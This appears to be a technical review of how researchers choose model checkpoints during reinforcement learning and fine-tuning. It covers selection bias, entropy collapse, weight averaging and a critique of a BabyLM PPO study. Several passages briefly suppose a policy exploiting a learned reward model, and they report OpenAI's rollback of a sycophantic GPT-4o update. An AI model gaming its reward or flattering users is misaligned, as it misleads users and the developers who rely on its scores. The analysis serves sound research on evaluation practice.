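Nearly all of the advantage over the last checkpoint comes from MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there are problems with both. For each combination of model and training set, Nguyen and colleagues tried values of p from 1 to 20 and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on MATH-500. Since p affects which checkpoint is selected, they were choosing checkpoints partly by their MATH-500 scores. They recommend default values of 3 for weaker models and 10 for stronger ones, which would avoid this problem, and report that these perform almost as well.

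AMC 2023 is a very small benchmark. With Qwen3-0.6B trained on the GSM8K problems, the scores were 50.8 ± 1.2 for UGCS, 52.5 ± 13.9 for validation reward and 47.5 ± 4.3 for the last checkpoint. Validation reward had the highest average, and UGCS stood out only for its small spread. Nguyen and colleagues say the benchmark has 50 problems, but the scores fit a set of 40. If it has 40, the three seeds together gave 61 correct answers out of 120 with UGCS, 63 with validation reward and 57 with the last checkpoint.

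The ± figures measure variation between three seeds and leave out the uncertainty from having so few problems. A model that solves half of 40 problems has a standard error of 7.9 points. The small spread is also not typical of UGCS, which had a spread of 6.1 points with Qwen2.5-0.5B and the same training set. The ± figures in that results table also seem to use two formulas. Those for validation reward and the last checkpoint are consistent with dividing by n − 1, and those for UGCS with dividing by n, which makes the same spread look about 18% smaller.

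UGCS beat the last checkpoint on AMC 2023 in eight of the nine combinations, more than one would expect by chance, which is some evidence in its favour. But the gain may partly come from tuning p on another mathematics benchmark, and the experiments don't separate the effect of tuning from that of the method itself.

The score is also noisy. At p = 3, it is based on only 24 questions. If the model solves about half of them, the standard error is between 3.6 and 10 points, depending on how often the 8 answers to a question agree. Different checkpoints are scored on different questions, because each window covers a different part of the training data.

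Nguyen and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, so they didn't test UGCS with a learned reward model. With one, UGCS would still rank checkpoints by proxy reward, and a policy that exploited the reward model on hard questions would score well. UGCS could also miss a sudden collapse. If the policy failed in the last five steps of a 100-step window, 95% of the questions would come from before the failure. The score would drop sharply only if the broken answers were uncertain enough to enter the top p%, so UGCS would mostly miss a collapse into confident repetition. Shorter windows would help, and Nguyen and colleagues found that ten steps worked about as well as 100 in a test with one model.

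### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints that are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. Each answers 500 questions, so each score has a standard error of

s = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 2.2 percentage points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning checkpoint will therefore score about 53.4%, although its true accuracy is 50%. This expected error of 3.4 points is below the limit given earlier, s√(2 log N), which is 4.8 points for ten checkpoints.

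The error is smaller when all the checkpoints answer the same questions, as they usually do. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score together and doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation c, the winner's average lead over the other scores is multiplied by √(1 − c). At c = 0.8, the winner looks about 1.5 points too good instead of 3.4.

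Real checkpoints do differ, so choosing the best score can bring a real gain as well as an illusory one. Let τ be the standard deviation of the checkpoints' true accuracies, and assume independent errors. The winner of ten then leads the average score by about 1.54√(τ² + s²), but its true lead is only

1.54 τ² / √(τ² + s²)

With τ = 1 and s = 2.2, the apparent lead is 3.8 points and the true lead is 0.6. This is regressional Goodhart again, with the validation score as the proxy. Testing on 5,000 questions instead of 500 would raise the true lead to about 1.3 points and cut the apparent lead to 1.9.

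The developer can remove this bias by picking a checkpoint on one set of questions and then scoring only that checkpoint on a fresh set. In the example with equal checkpoints, the expected second score is 50%, still with a standard error of 2.2 points. If a disappointing second score leads the developer to choose a different checkpoint, the second set has become part of the selection, and an unbiased estimate requires a third set.

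Scoring a checkpoint on the same episodes used to select it can change a study's conclusion. Smolyanskiy and Shock compared a policy trained inside a world model with one trained directly in the lander simulation. Each was the best of 20 saved policies on the same 100 episodes, where they scored 217 and 193 respectively. On 100 new episodes, they scored 190 and 184. The lead shrank from 24 points to 6, well within the noise, and Smolyanskiy and Shock withdrew their earlier claim that the world-model policy was better.

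Picking the best of several random seeds has the same flaw. If a researcher trains three equally good runs and keeps the best of all 30 checkpoints, the expected inflation in the first example rises from 3.4 to 4.6 points. Differences between seeds can be real, so releasing the best model is reasonable, but its score doesn't show what the training method usually achieves. It is also unfair to compare the best of 30 checkpoints from one method with a single checkpoint from another. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by choosing checkpoints the same way for every version of their robot policy.

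### Does selection beat keeping the last checkpoint?

The most careful measurements come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 completed runs with models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points in measured accuracy. The researchers wanted to know how much of this difference a developer could turn into better results on new questions.

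The evaluation questions were split in half, and the most accurate checkpoint on one half was compared with the last checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint scored 1.33 points higher than the last one on the half used to select it. On the other half it scored 0.05 points higher, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34, so almost all of the gain came from scoring the checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it.

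In separate tests, Chang and colleagues compared three rules for choosing a checkpoint using validation questions. The first picks the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second picks the one with the lowest validation loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers. The third, checkpoint agreement, needs no reference answers. It takes the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints and picks the checkpoint whose answers match these most often. The table shows each rule's gain over the last checkpoint on independent test questions, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

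| Selection rule | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common sense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | 0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) |
| Checkpoint agreement | 0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | 0.12 (−0.03 to 0.28) |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | −0.96 (−1.38 to −0.26) |

Choosing a checkpoint by validation loss was worse than keeping the last one. The other two rules clearly beat validation loss, but neither clearly beat keeping the last checkpoint. A paper that compares a new selection rule only with validation loss could therefore report a real improvement even if the rule is no better than keeping the last checkpoint.

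More validation data helped a little. When the checkpoint was chosen by correct answers, going from 32 examples to about 310 improved the choice by 0.32 points on mathematics, and going from 32 to 1,024 improved it by 0.87 points on common sense.

Checkpoint selection can matter much more in reinforcement learning. In the science runs of Yang and colleagues, performance fell from its peak by about ten times the standard error of a 500-question test. A rough evaluation is enough to avoid a checkpoint that bad. It can't reliably pick the best of several checkpoints near the peak, but the curve is flat there, so a wrong choice loses little performance. Checkpoint agreement could fail badly in such a run. If most of the saved policies shared an exploit, the most common answer would contain it.

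### Choosing the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts

Developers also choose a checkpoint before reinforcement learning begins, usually by fine-tuning a model on example responses and taking the version with the highest score. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that these scores don't reliably predict the results after reinforcement learning, partly because training on simple or uniform examples can produce high scores.

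In the ICML workshop paper *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) describe a case where the usual rule led to the worst starting point. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved versions after 1 to 5.8 epochs (passes through the data). They then trained each version for 400 steps using GRPO with no KL penalty, rewarding only programs that passed every test. They repeated the process with three seeds.

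In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one sampled program is correct, and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten is. The third column gives the highest result from evaluations run every 50 steps with 20 samples per problem. The last two columns come from a more thorough evaluation with 128 samples.

| Epochs of fine-tuning | pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | pass@10 before GRPO | pass@10 after GRPO |
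|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.663 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.660 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.675 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.700 | 0.553 |

The version that started with the highest pass@1 ended up worst on both measures. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the evaluation. The gap between the first and last rows is 0.325 in the peak scores and only 0.044 in the thorough evaluation. Taking the highest of several evaluations explains little of this difference, since the one-epoch model stayed within 5% of its peak until the end of training in the one seed described in detail. The thorough evaluation also shows that GRPO lowered pass@10 for all five models.

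Aphale and Liu's explanation is that long fine-tuning makes the model's answers too alike. GRPO learns from differences within a group of responses, so if all of them pass or all fail, every advantage is zero. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of this in a group of g responses is

p^g + (1 − p)^g

With groups of g = 8 samples, more than half of the groups would give no signal when the pass rate p is below 0.083. The 5.8-epoch model started at a pass@1 of 0.187, at which 19% of groups would give no signal. In one seed, its pass@1 fell to 0.020 by step 200, which raises that share to 85%. These percentages assume that all problems are equally hard. If the model never solved half of the problems and solved the rest 37% of the time, its pass@1 would still be about 0.187, but 51% of groups would give no signal.

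The formula explains why a failing model has trouble recovering, but not why its pass@1 fell. Aphale and Liu point to low entropy before GRPO. Over 15 runs, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the peak score, but pass@1 had a slightly stronger, negative correlation (−0.75). Both change with the length of fine-tuning, so these correlations can't identify the cause. When they fine-tuned the 5.8-epoch model with label smoothing, which spreads some probability over all tokens to raise entropy, its pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600. But its peak pass@10 was only 0.214, the lowest in the study, so high entropy is not enough. A KL penalty of 0.01, the only value they tried, didn't help either.

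Aphale and Liu propose rejecting any starting checkpoint with an entropy below 0.18 nats. In their conference slides, they credit this test with picking the 1.9-epoch model, which beat the 5.8-epoch model by 0.090 in the thorough evaluation. But the 1.9-epoch model's entropy was 0.163, so the test would have rejected it. Only the one-epoch model has a high enough average entropy to pass, and its advantage was 0.044.

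The reversal also didn't appear with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, whose pass@1 before GRPO was between 0.35 and 0.41. After GRPO, its four versions scored between 0.841 and 0.884 and kept the same ranking. A high supervised score is therefore not always a bad sign. If the budget allows, a short trial of reinforcement learning from two or three starting points is a more direct test than pass@1 or entropy.

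### Averaging weights instead of choosing

Averaging combines the weights of two models into one. If θ₀ stands for the weights before reinforcement learning and θ for those after it, the averaged model has the weights

θ_avg = (1 − w)θ₀ + wθ

Setting w = 0 gives the starting model, and w = 1 gives the fully trained one. The developer can try different values of w without further training. Early stopping also gives an intermediate model, but only from the checkpoints saved during training.

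Lin and colleagues' PPO runs often collapsed, and they tested averaging mainly with rejection sampling, a steadier method in which the model learns to imitate the best of n responses it generates. As the reward rose, OpenLLaMA-3B got worse at translation and reading comprehension, while its common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. They compared averaging with early stopping, penalties on weight changes and several other ways to limit this forgetting. For a given loss of ability, averaging retained more reward than nearly all of them.

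The paper suggests that the two models rely on partly different features of the text. An averaged model can use both sets of features, which are less likely to fail together. This should help most in the early layers, where different tasks need similar features. Averaging only those layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. The paper recommends w = 0.2, which by its formula keeps only a fifth of the change in weights.

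They also tried a separate w for each part of the network, chosen to maximise the reward while keeping the average w fixed. With three parts, this improved on a single w. With six or nine parts, the reward rose further but reading comprehension fell, so tuning even a handful of averaging weights can over-optimise a reward model. To test the three-part version without relying on their own reward model, they applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO. GPT-4 preferred the averaged model's responses to those of a strong reference model 9.3% of the time, up from 8.1% before averaging, and the reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9.

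Most of these experiments measure forgetting rather than over-optimisation, and a policy can keep its reading ability while still flattering users. Averaging should reduce flattery by moving the weights back towards the starting model, but it may also reduce real improvements, and choosing w still requires some measure of quality. Averaging is not a remedy for collapse either, because a model partway between the starting model and a broken final model is not guaranteed to work, and a single undefined weight in θ makes the average undefined too.

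Developers can also average weights during training. Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights, in which recent steps count most. At intervals it replaces the policy with this average and resets the average to the starting model. The policy recovers quickly after each reset, and in tests on translation, film-review sentiment and a technical chatbot with seven billion parameters, the method reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. *EMA Policy Gradient*, by Zhang and Ba, instead uses a moving average as the reference model for the KL penalty. The penalty then restrains sudden changes but allows slow drift, so a developer still has to decide when to stop training.

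## How have researchers justified evaluating an earlier checkpoint?

Papers that evaluate an earlier checkpoint usually explain the choice in a sentence or two, if at all. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, October 2025) gives a reason for the choice and enough detail for readers to test it.

### The BabyLM dialogue study

They trained a 135-million-parameter model on 10 million words of conversation between children and caregivers, then used PPO to try to make its replies more communicative. In each PPO step, the model replied to caregivers' utterances and received a score. A teacher model, Llama-3.2-3B, supplied childlike replies for comparison. Each of the four runs used a different proxy reward:

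- Word overlap with the teacher's reply, from 0 to 1.
- Similarity of meaning to the teacher's reply, from 0 to 1.
- A grade from 0 to 5 for how fitting and fluent the reply was, given by a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.
- Teacher confidence, from −1 to 1. The teacher estimates the probability of the model's reply, and the reward depends on how that reply ranks against ten that the teacher wrote itself.

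Padovani and colleagues planned to train for three epochs, but rewards sometimes dropped abruptly and scripts crashed. For consistency, they evaluated the models after the first epoch, except in the OLMo-graded run, where the reward fell before the epoch ended. For that run they used the checkpoint from step 5,000. They assumed that these steps "still provide a meaningful degree of fine-tuning before instability occurs".

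| Reward | Step evaluated | Reward curve | Zorro | Dialogue pairs | Entity tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | – | 65.5 | 64.3 | 30.7 |
| Word overlap | 13,750 | Low for a long time, then rose steadily | 62.5 | 62.0 | 16.2 |
| Similarity of meaning | 13,750 | Rose modestly | 64.7 | 61.1 | 34.6 |
| OLMo grade | 5,000 | Rose by about 0.5, fell from about step 3,000 | 65.2 | 60.6 | 36.0 |
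| Teacher confidence | 8,645 | Rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 | 63.7 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The scores are percentages. Zorro tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. The dialogue test checks whether it gives a child's real reply a higher probability than a random reply with the same number of words. Entity tracking tests whether a model can follow what happens to objects in a text.

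### Does the reason for step 5,000 hold?

The claim that step 5,000 comes before the instability conflicts with the reward curve, which began to fall around step 3,000. At 16 prompts per step (220,000 prompts over 13,750 steps in the first epoch), the model trained on about 32,000 more prompts between the start of the decline and the checkpoint. The claim could still be true if "instability" means a sharper fall later, but the paper doesn't give a step for one.

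The claim that 5,000 steps are a meaningful amount of training is easier to defend, because the model had clearly changed by then. PPO had lowered its score on the dialogue pairs, the test closest to the purpose of the training, from 64.3 to 60.6. Padovani and colleagues had set aside about 8,000 of these pairs for evaluation, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.5 points. The 3.7-point drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs.

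The other two scores rose, but not by enough to show an improvement. Zorro barely changed. Entity tracking rose by more than five points to the best result in the study, but the base model's score on this test had fluctuated between 20% and 40% during pretraining.

The paper reports no results for neighbouring checkpoints from the OLMo-graded run, so readers can't tell when the dialogue score fell. If it was still above 64.3 at step 3,000, an earlier checkpoint would have made the OLMo grade look like a useful reward. If it had been falling from the start, no checkpoint would have helped. Repeating the test at other checkpoints was practical, since the same study tracked dialogue pairs across 19 checkpoints from pretraining. The paper also reports no repeated PPO runs with different seeds, so the reward might not fall the same way in a second run.

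Differences in the amount of training also complicate comparisons between the four rewards. The OLMo-graded model had 36% as many steps as the models trained on word overlap and similarity of meaning, and the teacher-confidence model had 63% as many. Evaluating all four at step 5,000 would have removed this difference, but the word-overlap reward stayed low for a long time, so that model might not have learned much by then.

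The choice of checkpoint matters less for the paper's main conclusion, which is that DPO worked better than PPO. DPO on real children's replies scored 68.4 on the dialogue pairs, while all four PPO models scored below the base model. Another checkpoint of the OLMo-graded run would have had to score almost eight points higher to match DPO. The comparison favours DPO, though, because it trained directly on pairs of the same kind.

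### The teacher-confidence run

The teacher-confidence reward rose quickly from about 0.2 to 0.6, then fell to about 0.5 after the first epoch. A reward of 0.6 means that the teacher assigned the model's reply a probability at least as high as that of eight of its own ten replies. At the end of the first epoch, the model scored 1.8 points below the base model on Zorro and 0.6 points below it on the dialogue pairs, though the 0.6-point difference is within the test's noise.

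Padovani and colleagues think the rapid growth probably came from the small initial KL coefficient, η = 0.02. A weaker penalty lets the proxy reward grow further, but this run differed from the others in too many ways to isolate the effect of η.

The reward may have been easier to raise because its formula uses the total log-probability of a reply without adjusting for length, which favours short replies. For example, three tokens with a probability of 0.4 each have a total log-probability of −2.7, which is higher than the −4.1 for eight tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The model could therefore have improved its rank just by writing shorter replies, but the paper doesn't report their length. The OLMo grader, by contrast, was instructed to give low grades to replies that were too short.

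The scales also differ. Teacher confidence rose by 0.4, or 20% of its 2-point range, and the OLMo grade rose by 0.5, or 10% of its 5-point range. The effect of the penalty depends on the ratio of reward to η, so the same η would restrain these two runs differently.

The learning rate was lower than in the other runs, which would normally slow the growth of the reward. The program also calculated the KL penalty in a different mode, "abs", which adds up the absolute values of the log-ratios between the policy and the reference model. The usual penalty adds up the log-ratios themselves, so negative values partly cancel positive ones. If a reply has two tokens with log-ratios of 0.5 and −0.3, the usual sum is 0.2 and the "abs" sum is 0.8. At η = 0.02 this reply would lose as much reward as it would under the usual penalty at η = 0.08.

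The lower learning rate and the stricter penalty should both have slowed the reward's growth, so a small η is a plausible reason it grew so quickly. It is equally plausible that the reward was easy to increase. A researcher could test these explanations by repeating the run with only η changed, using several seeds for each value.

### Over-optimisation, collapse or neither?

The data don't establish over-optimisation in any of the four runs. In the word-overlap and teacher-confidence runs, the proxy reward rose while the scores on Zorro and the dialogue pairs ended below the base model's, which is consistent with over-optimisation. But each run has only one evaluated checkpoint, and Zorro measures grammar, which these rewards did not target directly. The dialogue test is closer to the goal, but it measures how a model ranks two given replies, and a model that ranks them correctly could still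 write poor replies.

The OLMo-graded run doesn't fit the usual pattern of over-optimisation, because the proxy reward itself fell. The fall would count as a collapse if it was abrupt, but the paper calls it "sharp" in one passage and steady in another. The nearly unchanged Zorro score suggests that the model had kept its knowledge of grammar at step 5,000, but doesn't show that its replies were still coherent. The paper has no curves for KL divergence, entropy or the critic's loss, which might have helped to identify a cause.

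Padovani and colleagues call the project a pilot study and acknowledge that they did not search extensively for good hyperparameters. The weak results may therefore come from the hyperparameters rather than the rewards. They also suggest that comparing each reply with a single teacher reply may have steered the model in the wrong direction, since a caregiver's remark can have many good answers.

### What each reason supports

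Most reasons for choosing a checkpoint fall into four groups, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| Reason | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budget | A comparison of methods after the same amount of training | Which method is better at its own peak |
| Best validation score | The choice of this checkpoint, as far as the validation measure is sound | How stable the method is, and how good the model is in ways the measure misses |
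| Last stable point | The claim that the model had not yet collapsed | Whether its quality had already peaked |
| Outside evidence of harm | The rejection of the later model | Whether the earlier model is good |

The justification for using step 5,000 is closest to choosing the last stable point, although the reward had already begun to decline. The other three BabyLM runs followed an equal-budget rule of one epoch each, but the epochs differed in length. Padovani and colleagues' table therefore mixes checkpoints chosen for two different reasons, and readers can't use it to compare the four rewards at equal budgets or at their best.

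### Equal budgets

A fixed stopping point prevents researchers from picking a checkpoint that favours their own method. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trained models to write weather reports, bases all its main comparisons on the policies at the final step, 163, and also plots every evaluated checkpoint. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the plots show the two training methods' curves for factual agreement crossing during training. The method called Direct RL finished slightly ahead, but a different number of training steps could have reversed that result.

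*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tests how much the rule for choosing a checkpoint affects results. It notes that most studies of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards don't specify their rule. The paper recalculates its own results using the checkpoint with the best overall score, the best one for each benchmark, and the one at a fixed common budget. Choosing peak checkpoints instead of the fixed budget added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new method, so the new method's advantage didn't come from choosing peaks. The main leads held under every rule, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

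Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark is the most misleading of these rules, because a row of three benchmark scores can then come from three different models, and there may be no single model that achieves all three.

Sometimes the budget reflects when time or computing power ran out. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open family of models, describes a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model first released after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The developers then continued the run to 2,300 steps, and the score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Performance had still not levelled off when they stopped for lack of computing power. The checkpoint at step 750 was therefore usable but far below the peak.

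### The best validation score

Many recent papers choose the checkpoint with the highest validation score and keep the test data separate. *AIPO* (2026) holds back part of the training data, evaluates its own method and the baselines on it every 10 steps, and applies the same selection rule to all of them. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares six checkpoints on 150 development examples and chooses the one at step 100 before running the final test on 945 other examples. These precautions remove most of the inflation that comes from reporting the score used for selection.

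Applying the same checkpoint-selection rule to every method is fair, but it can hide instability. In *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, a baseline that deteriorated late in training could still be evaluated at an earlier, better checkpoint. The reported scores alone would not show this deterioration, so the paper analyses the full training curves separately. It also notes that its error margins come from repeated evaluations of one trained checkpoint. Measuring variation between training runs would require more runs.

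Developers of released models sometimes select and test a checkpoint on the same benchmark. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes choosing the reinforcement-learning checkpoint with the best observed score on AIME 2024, which came after 90 steps. It then reports that those 90 steps raised AIME performance by more than 10%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so selection may account for part of that gain. The developers had a reason not to rely on the training reward, which correlated only weakly with the AIME scores.

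GitHub used an even smaller test of 19 items to choose between nearby checkpoints of its code-editing model. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), no checkpoint in the two final runs scored below 14, and GitHub shipped a checkpoint with the top score from each run. If a model has an 87% chance of passing each item, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 items, so one high score is weak evidence that a checkpoint is better than its neighbours. But both runs also had consecutive checkpoints that scored 18 or more, which is less likely to happen by chance.

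For its models that answer without long reasoning, *Olmo 3* ranked reinforcement-learning checkpoints by average benchmark score. It broke ties by giving more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help, so as not to favour long-winded models. It then tested the candidates by hand, in what it calls a "vibe test", to look for bad behaviour that the benchmarks didn't cover.

Using an average of this kind also involves a judgement about which abilities matter most. When the developers varied the amount of preference data for DPO, scores on a chat benchmark and a logic benchmark stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 comparisons, while the AIME 2024 score was still rising. No single stopping point was best for all three, so the best checkpoint depended on how the developers weighted them.

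Researchers can check their choice of checkpoint by repeating the selection on different parts of the validation data. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) split 100 prompts in half at random 200 times. Each time, it picked the best of eight checkpoints on one half and scored that checkpoint on the other. In six of seven settings, the most frequent winner was the checkpoint used for the main results. A checkpoint that won 190 of the 200 splits would be a clear choice, but one that won 60 might be no better than the others.

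### The last stable point

Zheng and colleagues argue that the best model should come before the collapse, which gives researchers a reason to discard later checkpoints. But the last stable checkpoint can be hard to save. Verma describes a failed run in which the policy's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps, and its answers shrank to about four tokens when they should have been several lines of code. With the default of saving every 500 steps, the last checkpoint before such a collapse could be hundreds of steps old.

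"Stable" also needs a definition that researchers fix before they see the evaluation scores. For example, they could take the last checkpoint before the reward, averaged over 100 steps, drops from its previous maximum by more than 5% of the reward scale. On the OLMo grade's 5-point scale, that would be a drop of 0.25, half of what the run had gained. Without a definition, researchers could move the checkpoint by thousands of steps and still call it stable.

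Comparing methods at their last stable points favours unstable methods, because it excludes their failures. Releasing a model from its last stable point is reasonable, but a claim about the training method should also include how often and when runs failed.

### Evidence of harm from outside the metrics

Sometimes the usual scores look good but other evidence shows a problem. *Paritok-4B* (2026), which describes a model that shortens text for coding agents, gives a small example from supervised fine-tuning. The last five checkpoints had similar scores, and the paper openly acknowledges that its figures alone would favour step 2,200. The developers released step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads, though four tests are few. The final checkpoint also visibly compressed some text more heavily than text that needed more compression.

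The best-known case is OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the withdrawn update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

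Before the launch, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results from the automated evaluations and the user trial more weight than the experts' unease. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

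OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that, according to three employees, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had created a discussion channel about sycophancy.

They also report that the restored version, from late March, was itself sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and the March version was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

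The evidence of harm was a good reason to withdraw the April version, but it didn't show that the March version was safe. OpenAI had already been running the March version and chose to return to it because of its known strengths. The two versions also came from different training recipes, not from one run, so comparing them doesn't show whether stopping the April training sooner would have prevented the flattery.

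OpenAI has since promised to include sycophancy in its launch evaluations and to block a launch on expert judgement even when user trials look good. Outside evidence is then used to choose the checkpoint, instead of to reverse the choice afterwards.

### What a report should disclose

A report should at least identify the checkpoint it evaluated. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) used PPO to control a local energy system, but the surviving records don't identify the policy behind the published results. Training reward peaked at about −8,900 at episode 95 and ended at about −22,100, and the paper can't attribute its results to either point in the run.

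The other details that readers need follow from the problems described above:

- **The amount of training.** The report should give the step, the number of prompts and the planned length of each run. "After one epoch" is not enough if the runs used different amounts of data.
- **The selection rule.** Readers need to know which data and measure the researchers used, how many checkpoints they compared, and whether they fixed the rule before seeing the results. If they made an exception, they should give the reason and the checkpoint that the rule would have chosen.
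- **Scores for other checkpoints.** The starting model, the chosen checkpoint and the last working checkpoint should take the same test, preferably along with the chosen checkpoint's neighbours. Chang and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen checkpoint with the final one and freezing the choice before the independent test.
- **The training curves and settings.** The most useful curves are the proxy reward, KL divergence and response length. To interpret them, readers also need the reward's scale, η, the way the program calculates the penalty, and the learning rate.
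- **All the runs.** The report should say how many runs the researchers started, with which seeds, and how many collapsed or crashed.
- **The role of human judgement.** If hands-on testing affected the choice, the report should say what the testers tried and what they found.

Researchers can also test whether their conclusion depends on the checkpoint. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained models under six conditions with three seeds each and evaluated two checkpoints per run, the one with the best validation accuracy and the final one at step 300. The trained models did better than the base model when limited to a small number of tokens and worse when allowed a large number. Both effects appeared in all 18 runs at both checkpoints, so the choice between the two checkpoints could not have produced them.

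Publishing the checkpoints lets other researchers study questions the original developers did not consider. For instance, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) evaluated 16 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, 13 of them from partway through reinforcement learning. It used the same 76 tasks to test every checkpoint for behaviour such as seeking power or resources.

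In the BabyLM study, a few extra evaluations would answer most of the open questions about step 5,000. These are evaluations of the OLMo-graded run at steps 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 and at the end of the first epoch, and of the other three runs at step 5,000. Repeating the OLMo-graded run with two more seeds would give a first indication of whether the fall in reward was typical.
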